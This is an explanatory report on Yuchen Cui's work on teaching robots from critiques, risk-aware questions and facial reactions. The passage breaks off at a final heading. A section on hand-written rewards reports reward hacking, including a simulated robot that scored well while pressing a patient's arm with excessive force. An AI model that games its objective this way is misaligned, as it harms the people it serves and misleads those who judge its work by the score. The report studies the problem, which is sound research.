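# Yuchen Cui's research on teaching robots from critiques, facial reactions, words and gestures

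## Yuchen Cui and the problem of learning what people want

Yuchen Cui is a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who studies how robots can learn what people want from feedback that takes little effort to give. She completed a PhD at the University of Texas at Austin in 2021 under Scott Niekum. Stanford ILIAD's *People* page lists her as a postdoctoral researcher from 2022 to 2024 in the group of Dorsa Sadigh, who designs algorithms for robots and other agents that interact with people. She started as an assistant professor of computer science on July 1, 2024, according to *New Faculty Hires* from UCLA Samueli, the university's engineering school. Her homepage also lists her as director of the UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab.

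Cui (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Non-Expert Teachers*, described her core objective as building agents that adapt to new environments and tasks by interacting with people who are not experts. Some of these teachers pay little attention and give sparse, noisy feedback, while others give a lot at once through words, facial expressions and gestures. A robot that needs hours of teaching also defeats its purpose of making people's lives easier. Cui takes two approaches to these problems. One is active learning, in which the robot chooses its questions so that it learns more from each answer, as in the critique algorithm ARC (2018). The other is to use the signals people give anyway, including reactions they didn't mean as teaching, as the EMPATHIC system (2020) does with facial reactions.

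Her lab, the UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab, now has a wider agenda. It aims to build robots that assist people in everyday environments, and it works on handling scarce and uneven demonstration data, making foundation models (large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks) dependable enough for robots, and designing autonomy that suits the people around it. In describing that last area, the lab warns that autonomy that doesn't account for its users can erode their skills, a concern that does not appear in the 2023 abstract. Cui appears to have made no public statement on AI risk, regulation or timelines.

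### Why hand-written reward functions go wrong

Suppose a robot arm is setting a table, and its owner wants a vase in the middle. A *state* is the whole situation at one moment, here the positions of the vase, the glasses and the arm. An *action* is anything the robot can do next, such as opening its gripper or moving ten centimetres to the left. A *policy* is a rule that tells the robot what to do in each state. A *reward function* gives each state a number that measures how good it is for the task, perhaps 1 when the vase stands in the middle and 0 otherwise. The robot looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. In the standard formulation, later rewards count for less because a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1.

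This reward function leaves out nearly everything the owner cares about. A robot that takes the short way through two glasses scores higher than one that goes around them, because it gets its reward sooner. The owner can add penalties for broken glass and spilled water, but must weight each new term against all the others, and the list has no obvious end. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward function $r^*$, which expresses the designer's preferences, is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy $\hat{r}$ instead.

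Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even experienced practitioners design reward functions largely by trial and error, and the results still suffer from reward hacking, where the agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the objective. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

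*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot on it, examines the result and revises the function. The researchers scored the trained robots with the benchmarks' own reward functions. On a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The only two raters were also authors on the paper, but the finding doesn't depend on their judgment alone, because the researchers also scripted policies that hop backwards or rock in place,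 and these earned comparable reward.

Having people watch a robot may not be a reliable way to repair its reward function, because they can't always tell from a video whether it has succeeded. Raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the assistive tasks. The researchers attribute the weaker correlation to factors like contact force, which affect success on the assistive tasks but are barely visible in a video.

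The table-setting robot is a small case of the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want. An optimizer pursues an objective that someone wrote down, but that objective differs from what the person meant. The case is small because there is one user and one task, and the user can usually see when the robot has gotten it wrong. It is also easier to study, because researchers can fix the "true" reward function in advance in a simulation, hide it from the robot, and measure how far the robot's policy falls short of the best one.

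### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. The robot observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The reward function can carry over to a new situation, such as a different table, where copying the person's original movements would not work.

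Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the problem is ill-posed. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum mention the extreme case of a reward function that is zero in every state. No action is then better than any other, so whatever the person did counts as optimal. Less trivial ambiguities matter more in practice. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Brown, Cui and Niekum describe a person who shows a robot once how to place a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup that happened to be there.

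Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function $R$ after demonstrations $D$ is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood $P(D \mid R)$, the probability that the person would have behaved this way if $R$ were what they wanted. In the form that Brown and colleagues use, the likelihood is

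$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\,c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\,c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the total discounted reward, under $R$, from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The denominator sums over all the actions $b$ available in that state. An action's probability therefore rises exponentially with its value. The person usually picks the best action, sometimes picks one that is nearly as good, and rarely picks a terrible one.

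The confidence parameter $c$ (Cui and Niekum write it as $\alpha$) sets how strongly the robot assumes that the person chooses well. Suppose there are two actions, with values 1 and 0. At $c = 0$, the person is assumed to choose at random, so the demonstration carries no information. At $c = 1$, the person picks the better action 73% of the time, and at $c = 5$, more than 99% of the time. Since $c$ multiplies the values, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $c$, so a value of $c$ means little without the scale of the rewards.

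This deals with the all-zero reward function. If every action has value zero, the model predicts random behaviour, and with four actions available, the probability of any given ten-step demonstration is about one in a million. A reward function under which the person would have taken each of those steps with 90% probability gives the same demonstration a probability of 35%. The demonstration therefore makes the all-zero function much less likely, though it doesn't rule it out. The vase example is harder to resolve. If the cup stood in the centre, then "centre of the table" and "above the cup" predict the same placement equally well, and repeating the demonstration will never distinguish them.

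Nobody can list every reward function, so the robot's software takes a random walk through them. At each step it changes the current candidate slightly, works out the best policy under the new one, compares how well the two candidates explain the evidence, and keeps the new one with a probability that depends on the comparison. The candidates it visits serve as a sample of the robot's beliefs. The computation is heavy because every step requires solving a planning problem, which is one reason the early work ran mostly on small simulated worlds.

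To separate the two explanations of the vase, the robot has to ask something. A standard way to choose the question is by information gain, the expected reduction in entropy, where entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$,

$$IG(q) = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(R \mid y)\right]$$

where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the robot's present beliefs about the reward function and $H(R \mid y)$ is what remains after answer $y$. If the two explanations are equally probable, the entropy is one bit. Moving the cup to a corner and asking the owner to place the vase again would settle the matter, so that question gains the full bit, provided the owner makes no mistakes. Asking with the cup still in the centre gains nothing.

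### Which kind of question to ask

The owner could also have answered by rating the robot's own attempt or choosing between two. Cui and Pallavi Koppol of Carnegie Mellon University jointly led a survey of what was known about how the form of an answer affects learning, *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021). It adopts four kinds of interaction from earlier work by Koppol and others, and illustrates them with a warehouse robot learning where to shelve new items.

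| Kind of interaction | What the person does | With the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstrates the right behaviour | Guides the robot through placing each item |
| Categorizing | Picks a label from a fixed set | Watches the robot shelve an item and gives one overall rating |
| Sorting | Ranks options that the robot presents | Orders several candidate shelf locations |
| Evaluating | Gives detailed feedback on the robot's actions | Adjusts an unstable grasp before the item falls |

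Categorizing and evaluating can start from the same robot motion, but categorizing gives one verdict on the whole motion, while evaluating gives a verdict on each stretch of it. The critiques in Cui's 2018 work are evaluations. Cui and colleagues extend information gain to compare all four kinds, using the most informative question that each kind allows. A robot that asks for a demonstration from a given state has only one possible question, but the person has endless possible answers. A robot that asks people to compare two out of ten motions has 45 possible questions, each with a couple of answers. If both motions are bad, the person has no way to describe a good one.

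The kind of interaction shapes the training data in two ways. One is through the form of the label and how the learning algorithm interprets it. Inverse reinforcement learning typically treats a demonstration as the best available action. A ranking establishes only that one option is better than another, so an algorithm that learns from rankings doesn't have to assume that either option was good, and it can end up outperforming its teacher. Ratings are harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues cite work from 2006 by Andrea Thomaz and others in which people's ratings reflected what they expected the agent to do next as well as what it had just done. Silence is even harder to interpret. Treating it as approval may speed up learning, but its meaning probably varies from one task to another.

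The other route is through the person, who may find some kinds of feedback hard to give well. Someone who has to rank two equally bad grasps will struggle to choose. Demonstrations on a physical robot are slow, so people provide fewer of them. People also demonstrate differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. They may deliberately choose a worse action because it conveys more, which undermines the usual assumption that a demonstration shows the best action. Some studies had shown that kinds of interaction differ in ease of use and mental load, and others that a heavier workload goes with poorer performance. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had directly tested whether these differences change what the robot learns.

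Cui and colleagues also object that many methods model the teacher as rational or "noisily rational", despite ample evidence from psychology that people are not rational decision makers, and often use the same model for every kind of feedback. The objection applies to Cui's own algorithms of 2018 and 2019, which rely on the likelihood formula above and so assume a noisily rational teacher. In that formula, mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. A person who sticks with a poor plan because of the effort already spent on it errs in the same direction each time, and no value of $c$ can represent this pattern.

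The survey's other main recommendation is a common measure of the effort teaching requires. Researchers had mostly measured effort by how long the interaction took or by how demanding people said it was. Duration misses much of what makes teaching tiring, and self-reported load varies enormously from person to person. In 2020, Erdem Bıyık and colleagues had proposed a richer measure that combines duration with a question's complexity and its similarity to earlier questions, but it covers only comparisons between two options. This gap is awkward for a research programme built on low-effort teaching, because without a shared measure nobody can say how many critiques take as much effort as one demonstration. Existing benchmarks could not provide that comparison because they did not capture fatigue, having replaced the human teacher with a stored dataset or an expert model trained by reinforcement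 learning.

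## Learning from critiques and asking where the risk is, 2018 to 2019

In Cui and Niekum's algorithm, Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC), the robot proposes a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and a person divides it into segments and labels each one good or bad. Earlier active methods picked out single states and asked for the best action in each. Cui and Niekum objected that people aren't used to choosing an action for a situation they see out of context, and that some won't know which actions the robot can take. People can often judge a motion that they couldn't perform. They can also give critiques remotely, so a robot that runs into trouble in a home could contact a call centre.

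ARC collects labels for segments of a trajectory because few trajectories are good or bad throughout. If a robot carries a vase neatly around the glasses but then sets it down on a plate, the first segment is good and the second is bad.

### How ARC chooses what to show

Each round has six steps:

1. The software samples reward functions from its current beliefs, using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.
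2. It works out the optimal policy for sampled reward functions and lets those policies generate candidate trajectories.
3. For each action in a candidate, it predicts how likely the person is to call the action good or bad, and how far each label would shift its beliefs.
4. It adds up the expected information gain along each candidate and shows the person the one with the highest total.
5. The person marks the segmentation points and labels the segments.
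6. Every action in a segment inherits the segment's label, and the software updates its beliefs.

Searching all possible trajectories would take too long. With four actions, there are already 65,536 eight-step sequences from a single starting state. Building a trajectory greedily, one action at a time, is faster but can leave the robot moving back and forth between two squares, which nobody could sensibly critique. A trajectory from an optimal policy at least follows one consistent reward function.

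The predictions in step 3 reuse the formula for demonstrations. ARC takes the probability $P(a\mid s,R)$ that the person would choose action $a$ in state $s$ if $R$ were what they wanted, and treats it as the probability that they would label the action good:

$$P(\text{good}\mid s,a,R)=P(a\mid s,R),\qquad P(\text{bad}\mid s,a,R)=1-P(a\mid s,R)$$

Multiplying these probabilities over all the labelled actions gives the likelihood of all the person's labels so far. A "bad" label counts against every reward function under which the action would have been a good choice.

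Suppose, using invented numbers, that two reward functions are equally likely. Under one, an action has a 0.9 chance of being labelled good, and under the other only 0.2. A "good" label raises the probability of the first reward function from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, while a "bad" label lowers it to 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. The robot starts with one bit of uncertainty and would have 0.68 bits left after "good" and 0.50 after "bad". Since "good" has a probability of 0.55, the expected gain is about 0.40 bits.

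ARC estimates this gain from its samples by measuring how far each possible label would move the distribution and weighting the result by the label's probability. The estimate for later actions in a trajectory depends on guesses about how the person will label the earlier ones, so ARC multiplies the gain by 0.9 for each further step.

The formula for "good" is flawed because it treats approving an action as if it were choosing it. If two actions are equally optimal, a careful person would call either one good, but the formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being labelled good. With four equally good actions, the probability drops to 0.25, so the model predicts that the person will reject a good action three times out of four. Correct labels then favour reward functions with a single best action over the true one. Cui and Niekum included ties in one of their test tasks, but they averaged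 its results with those of three others, which makes the effect hard to see.

### What the simulations measured

The main tests used 8×8 gridworlds, maps in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Each square had a random combination of features, and the true reward was a weighted sum of them. Cui and Niekum ran 100 random worlds each with 8, 16, 32 and 48 features. They compared ARC with randomly chosen trajectories and with active sampling, a 2009 method by Manuel Lopes and colleagues that asks for demonstrations where the robot is least sure what the person would do.

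Active sampling had an advantage because it received eight demonstrations in each round, each revealing a best action. ARC received labels for an eight-step trajectory, and a "bad" label only rules out one action. In the worlds with 48 features, ARC beat random trajectories by a wide margin but trailed active sampling, catching up slowly. After 12 rounds the two were close, and ARC was ahead in the worlds with fewer features. This is probably because ARC's choice of trajectory depends on the accuracy of its current estimates, which become roughly right sooner in a simple world.

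ARC did better in a simulation of a robot placing an object relative to two others on a table. Cui and Niekum described each position with 32 features and tested four true reward functions 100 times each. After five rounds, ARC had lower policy loss than either rival, meaning its policy performed closer to the best possible one. Its queries clustered around the high-reward positions, where a few labels can determine which features matter most.

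The claim that ARC saves effort depends on how Cui and Niekum measured effort. They counted each segmentation point, demonstration or label as one unit, and each repeated demonstration or label as a tenth of a unit. An eight-step trajectory needed about two segmentation points on average, so a round of ARC took far less effort than eight new demonstrations. ARC did better than the two methods it was compared with on this measure, which leaves out the time it takes to watch the trajectory and find the boundary. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the volume of feedback can also be measured by time per query, and ARC's lead might shrink on that measure.

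Some evidence from people suggests that different kinds of feedback should not be treated as equally demanding. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared 12 people who chose between pairs of trajectories with 12 others who physically guided a robot arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, but this difference was not statistically significant.

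A simulated expert with access to the true reward function gave every label in the ARC experiments, using the optimal policy to place each boundary. Cui and Niekum also tested noise levels of up to 40%, and found that at 40% ARC did better with a lower confidence parameter $c$, which treats each label as weaker evidence. This is encouraging, but people's mistakes may follow a pattern. Someone who habitually marks a boundary two steps late mislabels the same part of every bad segment, and lowering $c$ only makes the robot slower to learn the error. Cui and Niekum said they planned a study with human teachers.

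### From uncertainty to risk

A robot can be uncertain about things that don't affect how well it does its job. ActiveVaR is a method that takes this into account. It looks for situations where the robot's current policy could turn out badly. Brown and colleagues presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in October 2018, although some lists date it to 2019.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the optimal policy for the most probable reward function, which is the robot's best guess at what to do. If the true reward function were $R$, the policy loss from starting in state $s$ would be

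$$L_R(s)=V^*_R(s)-V^{\hat\pi}_R(s)$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of behaving optimally from $s$ and $V^{\hat\pi}_R(s)$ is the value of following the robot's policy. The robot doesn't know $R$, so it computes the loss under every sampled reward function and sorts the results. The 95% Value-at-Risk is the loss that 95% of them do not exceed.

The calculation comes from Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which also accounts for the error from using a limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, its formula uses the 961st smallest loss instead of the more obvious 950th, to be 95% confident of not underestimating the Value-at-Risk.

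The most uncertain state need not be the riskiest, as an invented example shows. A robot has no idea whether a fork goes to the left or right of the plate, and a mistake loses 1 point. It is 90% sure that a hot pan can go straight on the table, but a mistake there loses 100 points. The robot has a full bit of uncertainty about the fork and less than half a bit about the pan. But the 95% Value-at-Risk is 1 for the fork and 100 for the pan, so a robot using ActiveVaR would ask about the pan. This measure ignores losses that have less than a 5% chance of happening. If the chance of ruining the table were 4% instead of 10%, the pan's Value-at-Risk would be zero, and the robot would ask about the fork. Brown and Niekum mention alternatives such as Conditional Value-at-Risk, which averages the losses in the tail.

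Once the robot has found the riskiest state, it can ask the person for the right action there, or run its current policy from that state and ask for a critique. It then updates its beliefs and repeats the process until the Value-at-Risk of every state is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. Brown and Niekum's motivating example was a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed and should keep asking for demonstrations until its possible loss is acceptably small.

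A threshold in raw reward units is hard to choose, so Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the value of the optimal policy. A threshold of 5% then means that the robot's policy should earn at least 95% of the best possible return. This method fails when that return is zero or negative, as can happen in a task that penalizes every step. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a more robust scale, dividing the loss by the difference in value between the optimal policy and a random one, so that 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than acting at random.

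### Gridworlds, driving and setting a table

In gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced policy loss faster than active sampling when both asked for single actions. In a small example that shows why, the agent could not avoid crossing blue terrain from the squares on the right side of the map. Active sampling kept querying those squares because the person's choice of action there was uncertain. ActiveVaR moved on to a square near yellow terrain, where the answer could change the outcome.

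With critiques, ARC still learned more from each trajectory. But it took an average of 866 seconds (more than 14 minutes) to choose one, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. ARC has to rerun its sampling for the possible labels of each action, whereas ActiveVaR reuses values that the sampling has already produced. Few people would wait that long between questions, so ActiveVaR is more practical for a robot working with someone in real time.

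Its lead over random critiques was modest in these worlds. Brown and colleagues attributed this to dense features and rewards, which make almost any question informative. The lead grew when they built worlds with sparse rewards and only a few informative starting states. In a related test, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case policy loss below 0.01.

The driving test used a simulated three-lane highway with slower cars to avoid. The researchers gave demonstrations by driving the car from a keyboard. As they added more, the riskiest states shifted towards rare situations that their driving had not covered. These are sensible things for a learner to ask about, but the task had no known true reward function, so the researchers could not measure how much the questions helped.

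For table setting, the robot had to learn to put a vase in the centre of a table with four other objects, or a spoon in a bowl among six distractors. The reward for a position was a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each object and nine more at fixed points on the table, so the robot could represent both "near the bowl" and "in the centre". Before requesting each demonstration, the software generated 50 new arrangements and calculated the Value-at-Risk of each, based on how far the robot's placement might be from the right one. It then requested a demonstration for the arrangement with the highest Value-at-Risk.

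Over 100 trials, these questions led to smaller placement errors than random questions did. The 95% Value-at-Risk stayed above the actual worst error and moved closer to it as the number of demonstrations grew. Running this many trials was possible because the demonstrations were synthetic, so nobody had to move the objects by hand. Brown and colleagues then checked the learned rewards on a real robot arm.

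ActiveVaR needs someone to answer its questions. At the same conference, Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, considered what a robot should do once the person has stopped giving feedback. They identified ARC as the most relevant earlier work, but their robot learned from physical corrections, such as a push away from a laptop. If the push teaches the robot to avoid the laptop but leaves uncertainty about the table beside it, their risk-sensitive method keeps the robot away from both.

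### When the bound fails

Brown and colleagues say their approach can let a robot determine when it has had enough demonstrations to perform a task safely. The underlying bound performs very well in favourable conditions. In tests on 200 random gridworlds, Brown and Niekum found that the 95% Value-at-Risk bound covered the true policy loss 98% of the time. An older theoretical guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the bound they got from one. They also used a single demonstration of safe driving to rank three driving policies. Their bound put the safe policy first and one that deliberately hit other cars last, while a cruder worst-case bound ranked the safe policy below both of the others.

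These losses are all calculated under the sampled reward functions, so if the true reward function is not among the candidates, the bound does not apply to the loss under the true one. The table-setting robot can represent preferences about where the vase stands relative to the objects and the nine fixed points, but no choice of weights can express an owner's preference for having the vase's handle turned towards the wall. The robot could become certain about the vase's position and stop asking once its Value-at-Risk fell below the threshold, even if the handle pointed the wrong way.

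The bound also depends on the model of the person. Brown and Niekum tested this with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. With $c$ above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate. With $c = 50$, it often underestimated the true loss, because the software treated random actions as deliberate and fitted reward functions to them. An overconfident model therefore makes the robot stop too early. Brown and Niekum left choosing $c$ for a particular person to future work.

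Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to deal with. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a gridworld who looks at most four steps ahead, and so walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one farther away. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, and more demonstrations like this will make it more confident. In simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

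In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved that a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary designs the bias. They also identified what they consider reasonable assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so a better model of people should give a better reward function. But a robot can't compute a safety margin from this result unless someone knows how wrong its model is, and ActiveVaR's stopping rule includes no such margin.

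### Active reward learning in 2025 and 2026

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) gave the first guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning from noisy demonstrators. Their method, PAC-EIG, chooses the question expected to reveal the most about where the robot's policy is wrong. They proved an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed to make policy loss small with high probability. ActiveVaR's stopping rule checks this kind of condition on policy loss.

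The limit is far too loose to plan with. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions and a 10% allowance for failure, the limit is over two billion demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid of that size, a variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the target within 50 demonstrations. Plain PAC-EIG, which the proof covers, did about as well as ActiveVaR.

Bajgar and colleagues also found a weakness in ActiveVaR. Suppose a robot makes two choices in a row without knowing which option is better in either. The first choice gains or loses 2 points, and the second gains or loses 10. The possible loss from the first state includes any loss from the second choice, so ActiveVaR queries the first choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the answer reduces the expected policy loss, averaged over the two states, from 10.5 to 9.5. Querying the second choice would have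 reduced it to 1. The researchers still call ActiveVaR a strong option, and it roughly matched their own methods on another grid.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot choose the environment in which the person demonstrates, much as the table-setting robot chose its arrangements. Their algorithm first cycles through all the available environments, because early estimates are too poor to guide the choice, and then picks the most informative one. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives and has a guarantee for transfer to other environments. If the model of the demonstrator is wrong, the guarantee gains an extra error term proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal, and someone still has to know how large that error is.

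Many researchers now ask people to compare trajectories instead of critiquing one. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that choosing comparisons by information gain made learning ten times more data-efficient than the baselines of the time. An "about the same" option helped further, and it lets people report the ties that ARC's formula handles badly. Tests have also moved beyond gridworlds. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random questions on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of benchmark datasets for reinforcement learning, and includes a test with preference labels from crowd workers.

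Merker and colleagues changed the model of the person to allow for uneven attention. Using a single $c$ assumes that people attend equally to everything that matters, but someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may watch the laptop and forget about the person sitting nearby. Their method identifies the neglected features, discards the apparent evidence about them from the demonstrations, and asks questions about them. It can also prompt the demonstrator to focus on a particular feature. In simulation, the corrected beliefs outperformed the standard method by 13% after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case.

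In a study with 12 people, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, although the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected instead of making it find out. The explanations also reduced workload, but some participants found it restrictive to judge one feature at a time, and one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give that feature against the others. The simulations showed a similar problem. When only one feature had been neglected, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest.

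## Learning from facial reactions, 2020

Critiquing a robot takes attention, but people also react to machines without meaning to teach them, for example by scowling at a robot vacuum. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent could learn a task from such reactions, which they call *implicit feedback*. They expected it to be less informative per minute than deliberate teaching, but it takes no extra effort from the person.

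In their definition of the problem, a person $\mathcal{H}$ has a reward function $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ that the agent never sees. As the agent acts, it receives the person's reactions as observations $x$. An observation function $\Xi$ gives the probability of each observation, given what the agent has done and what the person wants. The agent's goal is to maximize its reward under $R^{\mathcal{H}}$.

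The problem is hard because nobody knows $\Xi$. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Reactions can come after an event or in anticipation of it, and some last less than half a second. EMPATHIC deals with this in two stages. In the first, researchers record people watching an agent perform a task whose reward function is known, and train a *reaction mapping* on the recorded reactions paired with the rewards. In the second, someone watches an agent whose task reward is unknown, and the mapping estimates that reward from the person's reactions. The mapping's only input is the recording of the person, with no information about the agent's state or actions, so in principle it can work on a new task.

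### The Robotaxi study

In the first stage, 17 people watched Robotaxi, a simulated vehicle on an 8×8 map. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Most participants were computer science students, and the average age was 20.

Each participant started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each of three sessions. Every point the vehicle won or lost was worth a dollar to the participant, which gave participants a reason to want a high score under the known reward function. They also chose their own vehicle. The choice affected only the vehicle's appearance but might have made them care more about how it did. The researchers told participants that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes" but did not mention teaching.

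The vehicle did not learn during these sessions. It chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and chose again after each pickup or collision. It also had a 10% chance of choosing again at each step. The researchers hoped that these changes would surprise people and produce more reactions.

Before training a model, the six authors tried to rank the game's three objects by reward themselves, watching the recorded faces beside a version of the game that hid what each object was. They scored their rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. Their mean score was 0.209, which amounts to ordering about 1.8 of the three pairs of objects correctly, against 1.5 by chance. Only one author, who scored 0.569, did significantly better than guessing, so the faces contained usable information that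 most of the authors couldn't reliably extract.

### From video to a belief about rewards

The video has 30 frames per second. In each frame, OpenFace 2.0, an open-source toolkit, measures the position and angle of the head and the activation of *facial action units*, which are small movements such as raising the outer brow or pulling up the corner of the lips. To detect nods and head shakes, the software subtracts the average head pose and measures how quickly the head moves back and forth by applying a Fourier transform to the last 50 frames. It then merges neighbouring frames, keeping the highest value of each feature.

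A small neural network takes 13 merged frames, starting at the event, and outputs probabilities for the rewards +6, −1 and −5. Because it needs the frames that follow the event, its predictions are always delayed. Training penalized the network for predicting the wrong reward, with a further penalty for getting the sign wrong. It was also trained to predict seven gestures, including smiles, frowns and eye-rolls, which two of the authors had marked by hand without seeing the game. The network has no category for zero reward, so in Robotaxi the agent needs a separate signal that it has hit something.

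Three objects and three rewards allow six possible rankings. For a ranking $m$, an event's reward $q$ and a reaction $x$, the update is

$$P(m\mid q,x)\propto P(q\mid x,m)\,P(m)$$

This example uses invented readings. All six rankings start with a probability of 1/6. The vehicle picks up a passenger, and the mapping assigns the observer's reaction probabilities of 0.6 for +6, 0.25 for −1 and 0.15 for −5. The two rankings that put passengers first rise to 0.30 each. The vehicle then hits a roadblock, and the mapping assigns that reaction probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, in the same order.

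| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | After the pickup | After the roadblock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.075 | 0.11 |

After two uncertain readings, the agent assigns a 68% probability to passengers being worth the most. Individual reactions can be unclear, as long as the readings favor the correct answer on average. But this problem is far smaller than those in the critique experiments, where the reward depended on up to 48 features.

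### Results on recordings, live observers and a robot arm

The first test used one session from each participant that had been left out of training, though the network had trained on other sessions from the same people. Its rankings were significantly better than guessing ($p = 0.0024$), meaning that guessing would produce a result this strong about once in 400 tries. Without the hand-marked gestures, $p$ was 0.0207. The network generally did badly on the people whose faces the authors had also found hard to read.

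In the live test, which used ten new observers, the vehicle changed its behaviour as it updated its beliefs about the rewards. It did better than a random policy in nine sessions, and the difference was significant in eight. Seven sessions ended with the highest probability on rewards that lead to optimal behaviour. Only three ended with the probability concentrated on the two rankings that put passengers first.

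Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, Cui and colleagues recruited friends for this test and ran it in their own homes. They did not pay the observers, who therefore had no financial stake in how the vehicle performed, and they skipped the practice drive that earlier participants had taken. They suspect that both changes made the results worse. But friends of the researchers may not react as strangers would. The test is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the system would work for ordinary users.

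The third test applied the mapping to a robot arm that sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original 17 participants watched it, earning $2 for each can it put in the bin and losing $1 for any other object. The researchers retrained the network to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative, then averaged its output over each motion and over everyone who watched that motion. The ranking of the eight motions by this score correlated with the ranking by their true returns ($\tau = 0.70$, $p = 0.034$).

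That is a good result for a network that had only seen reactions to a driving game. But the test covered only eight motions, and the viewers were people who also appeared in the training data. The result also depends on pooling reactions from many viewers, and a household robot might have only one. The average scores were all between 0.045 and 0.163, and they ranked the motions without giving a cutoff between good and bad.

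### Smiles and other signals that failed

Smiles made up a large share of the gestures, but they did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated them as approval. Frowns and nods were more useful, and typically came about 1.5 seconds after the events they went with. No single gesture distinguished well between −1 and −5 events, so an agent might learn that a person dislikes two outcomes without learning that one is five times worse.

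Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from the same faces, including an action's long-run value, its advantage (how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour) and whether it was optimal. In every case, the networks memorized the training data and did no better on new data than a constant guess. The researchers suspect that timing was the cause. Two consecutive moments look almost the same on video, but an action can be optimal at one and not at the next. Events with non-zero rewards are further apart, which makes them easier to match to a reaction.

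EMPATHIC therefore learned what people thought of events that had just happened, but not whether they thought the vehicle was heading the right way. Their opinion of its direction would matter more in a task where mistakes take time to show.

### Implicit feedback before and after EMPATHIC

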